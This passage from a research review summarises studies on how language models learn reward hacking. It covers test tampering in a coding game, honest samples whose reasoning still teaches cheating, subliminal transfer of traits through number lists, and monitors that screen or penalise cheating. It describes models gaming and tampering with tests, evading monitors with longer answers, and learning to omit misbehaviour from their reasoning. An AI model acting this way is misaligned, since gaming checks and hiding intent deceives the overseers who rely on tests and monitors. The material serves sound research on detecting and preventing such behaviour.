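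A behavior must appear in the samples to earn a reward, but it can be rare. Each training step used 256 samples, eight for each of 32 problems. If a model cheats 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 256 samples contains cheating. On a problem the model can't solve, that sample is probably the only one of the eight to pass, in which case GRPO gives it a weight of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The only effect of fine-tuning on a few cheating samples may have been to make cheating common enough for this to happen.

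Two comparisons suggest that the cheating samples were to blame. When Khalifa and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, six of the eight models (all but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) never learned to cheat and got better at the game. The researchers also removed the cheating samples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other countermeasure they tried.

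Some models cheated little even after training on the contaminated data. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did, and the cheating rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether these smaller models had seen too little cheating, the researchers built training sets of exactly 2,000 samples and replaced honest samples with cheating ones. The table gives the approximate cheating rates that three small models reached under reinforcement learning.

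| Model | 5% of samples cheat | 10% or 20% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on about 190 cheating samples among 15,599, but reached 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. For this model, the share of cheating samples seems to matter more than their number. The last row is harder to interpret because Qwen2.5-3B had learned to cheat about 60% of the time without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on mostly honest samples may have made that model cheat less.

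Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also seems to have learned a particular way of cheating from the samples. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it nearly always tampered with the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat by reinforcement learning alone, changed the problem instead. The cheating carried over to other tasks in a different form. On HumanEval, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that cheated, among those that passed the visible tests, rose from 3% before any training to 38% at the end of training. A language model identified the cheating solutions, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

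The experiment covers one simple, overt kind of cheating in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Developers can prevent it by checking each answer against their own copies of the test and the problem, which the model can't edit. It is harder to guard against fine-tuned models that, like these, look honest until a later stage of training rewards cheating.

### Honest samples that taught cheating

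The harmful samples in Countdown-Code were false positives that a stricter filter would have removed. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce the same kind of habit from only honest samples.

The researchers used simple programming problems that came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A solution counted as cheating if it included a special case to satisfy a test instead of solving the problem in general. The generator, GPT-4o-mini, had a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the question) that told it to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and 28% of its solutions cheated. The researchers drew ten solutions per problem and kept one honest solution at random, if there was one. A language model identified the cheating solutions. The researchers then checked many of the samples by hand and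 removed two or three cheating solutions that the model had missed, which left 146 samples.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these samples without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more than before training. When they trained on the same samples but left the system prompt in, it cheated less.

They also trained three other models on GPT-4o-mini's samples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both cheated often before this training. In every model, training without the system prompt led to more cheating than training with it. One explanation is that the samples' honest endings discourage cheating, while the reasoning before them makes a model more likely to consider it. A model that already often considers cheating would mostly learn from the endings.

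The reasoning in these samples is also the main objection to calling them clean. It mentioned the tests in about 50% of samples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one sample, the reasoning raised the option of working around the incorrect expected results, then settled on writing the correct logic first. The final code did not game the tests, so the filter kept the sample. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that training reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. Training on the code alone would test this directly, but they did not run that experiment.

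Readers of the post also objected to its claim that training on honest samples without the system prompt produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on samples that all cheated. The ordinary training kept the system prompt, so it taught the model to cheat when told to, which encourages less cheating on problems without that instruction. A fairer comparison removes the prompt in both cases, and there the cheating samples produced more cheating than the honest ones.

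The other objection was that the filter may have selected problems as well as solutions. If it removed the problems where cheating is easy, then in the remaining samples the model would be talking about cheating only where cheating is difficult. Drawing ten solutions per problem makes this less likely. Even if the model cheats on a problem 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten solutions is honest.

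The result comes from one kind of coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers say this mechanism almost certainly isn't why frontier models cheat today. But the result does make the sampling prompt part of the selection procedure. A later paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025), reversed the change of prompts. The researchers generated answers under neutral prompts or ones that discouraged misbehavior, then trained under more permissive ones. In one test, they applied best-of-50 to GPT-4.1-mini with a judge that rewarded superficial criteria such as keywords, then fine-tuned the model on the winners. Using the same prompt for sampling and training increased the model's exploitation of the criteria, whatever the prompt said. Switching to a permissive prompt for training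 reduced the exploitation but made the model slightly worse at following instructions.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

A careful reader could have noticed the suspicious reasoning in those 146 samples, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, reading the samples reveals nothing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and ask for its favorite animal.

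*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this experiment in which the original model named a cat as an animal it loves in 8% of its answers, and students trained on 100,000 number sequences did so in 42%. When the system prompt told the teacher to hate cats, the figure was 39%, so the students had mostly picked up the topic and not the attitude. This varied by trait. Students named crimson as their favorite color 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

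Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. Their explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. The table gives their results for models with 160 million parameters. A run counts as a transfer if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did.

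| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

In expert iteration, the generator and the model being trained normally share a base model, so the condition for strong transfer holds. But the generator can only pass on a trait that the trained model lacks, and if the models and prompts are identical, there may be no such trait. Azarbal and colleagues created a difference by sampling under a special prompt and then removing it. Their effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the samples, so part of it may have been subliminal. The samples also affected other models, so subliminal transfer can't explain the whole effect.

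The size of the effect is hard to predict. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model named a wolf 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%. Without the system prompt used in its training, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). Tang and colleagues found transfer in a smaller model even when they trained all its weights.

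Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal lies in number frequencies. They replaced every number in the training data with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Training on the resulting lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in one model family and 5% to 36% in another. Where frequencies carry the trait, no single list contains evidence of it, so a rule that judges samples one at a time can't detect it. Frequencies matter less in some larger models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

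A selection rule can also introduce a trait when no biased teacher wrote any of the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) started from 740,000 existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It scored each pair by how much a system prompt describing a trait, such as sycophancy, increased a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, and used the scores to select 25,000 pairs. Several different student models trained on those pairs showed more of the trait than students trained on random pairs. The selection was deliberate, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary judge's leanings would have the same effect by accident.

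In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned behavior also passed from teacher to student, even when the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored its tokens.

### Dropping flagged samples during training

If a filter misses cheating, a developer can add a monitor that looks for it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared several monitors in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a loophole that let a solution interfere with its own test. Before training, the model tried this 0.09% of the time. After training without a monitor, it cheated 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem but also interfered with the test.

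The researchers tried both screening and penalizing flagged samples. When screening, they dropped the sample, much as a rejection-sampling filter would, so it had no effect on training. When penalizing, they kept the sample but subtracted the value of a correct solution from its reward.

With a monitor that was always right, penalties reduced cheating to about zero, and screening left it at 0.9%. Screening removes cheating samples but does not discourage the tendency to produce them. The monitor flagged only samples that passed by cheating, so correct solutions that also interfered with the test remained in the training data, and interference became more common.

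Less accurate monitors made screening riskier. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time. If a tenth of the samples contain cheating, so do 1.2% of those that pass screening, the same share as in Countdown-Code. If half the samples contain cheating, the share after screening is 10%. In one run, a monitor that used the model's internal activations eventually dropped more than half the samples, and the cheating samples it missed dominated the rest.

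A language-model judge caught 85% to 95% of the cheating but wrongly flagged so many honest samples that its overall accuracy was about 50%. With this judge, two of three screening runs ended in widespread cheating. Across all monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening reduced coding ability by 2.3 points less than the penalty did, because screening only discards a wrongly flagged sample, whereas a penalty discourages whatever the sample contains.

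Penalties can also fail, because with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a cheating sample keeps on average a tenth of the reward for a correct solution. That can be more than a typical sample earns when most solutions are wrong. Some models also seemed to learn to evade the monitors, for example by writing longer answers, which the judge graded less accurately. The researchers ran each setting only three times, and most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a great deal, so small differences between monitors mean little.

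### Checks that look past the final answer

A rule applied only to final outputs doesn't test the reasoning behind them or the habits a model learns from training on them. Some of the missing checks are easy to run. In Countdown-Code, a program that compares the files before and after each solution would have caught every case of cheating. Reading a random selection of the kept samples also helps, but the selection has to be large. If 1.2% of the kept samples contain cheating, someone who reads 100 of them has a 30% chance of seeing none, and would need to read about 250 to reduce that chance to 5%.

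Checking the reasoning separately from the answer would have caught many of the suspicious samples in the experiment with honest solutions. Azarbal estimated that halving the number of samples that mention the tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models, but did not test this. However, the follow-up study notes that training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can teach the model to leave its misbehavior out of the reasoning. Sampling and training under the same neutral prompt is safer because it avoids drawing out the unwanted reasoning.

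Other checks examine the trained model. Testing Khalifa and colleagues' models right after fine-tuning would have found almost no cheating, but a short trial of reinforcement learning with the same flawed test, plus a separate, exact count of cheating, would have exposed the problem in the most susceptible models. For subliminal traits, a developer can use a different base model as the generator, or compare the trained model with a control trained on samples generated without the special prompt.

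Amjith and colleagues looked for traits in the weights. Their "weight lens" takes the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and finds the words the change promotes. It identified the trait of nearly every student without access to the training data. Those traits were animals, colors and other things a single word can name, so a habit such as tampering with tests may be harder to find this way.
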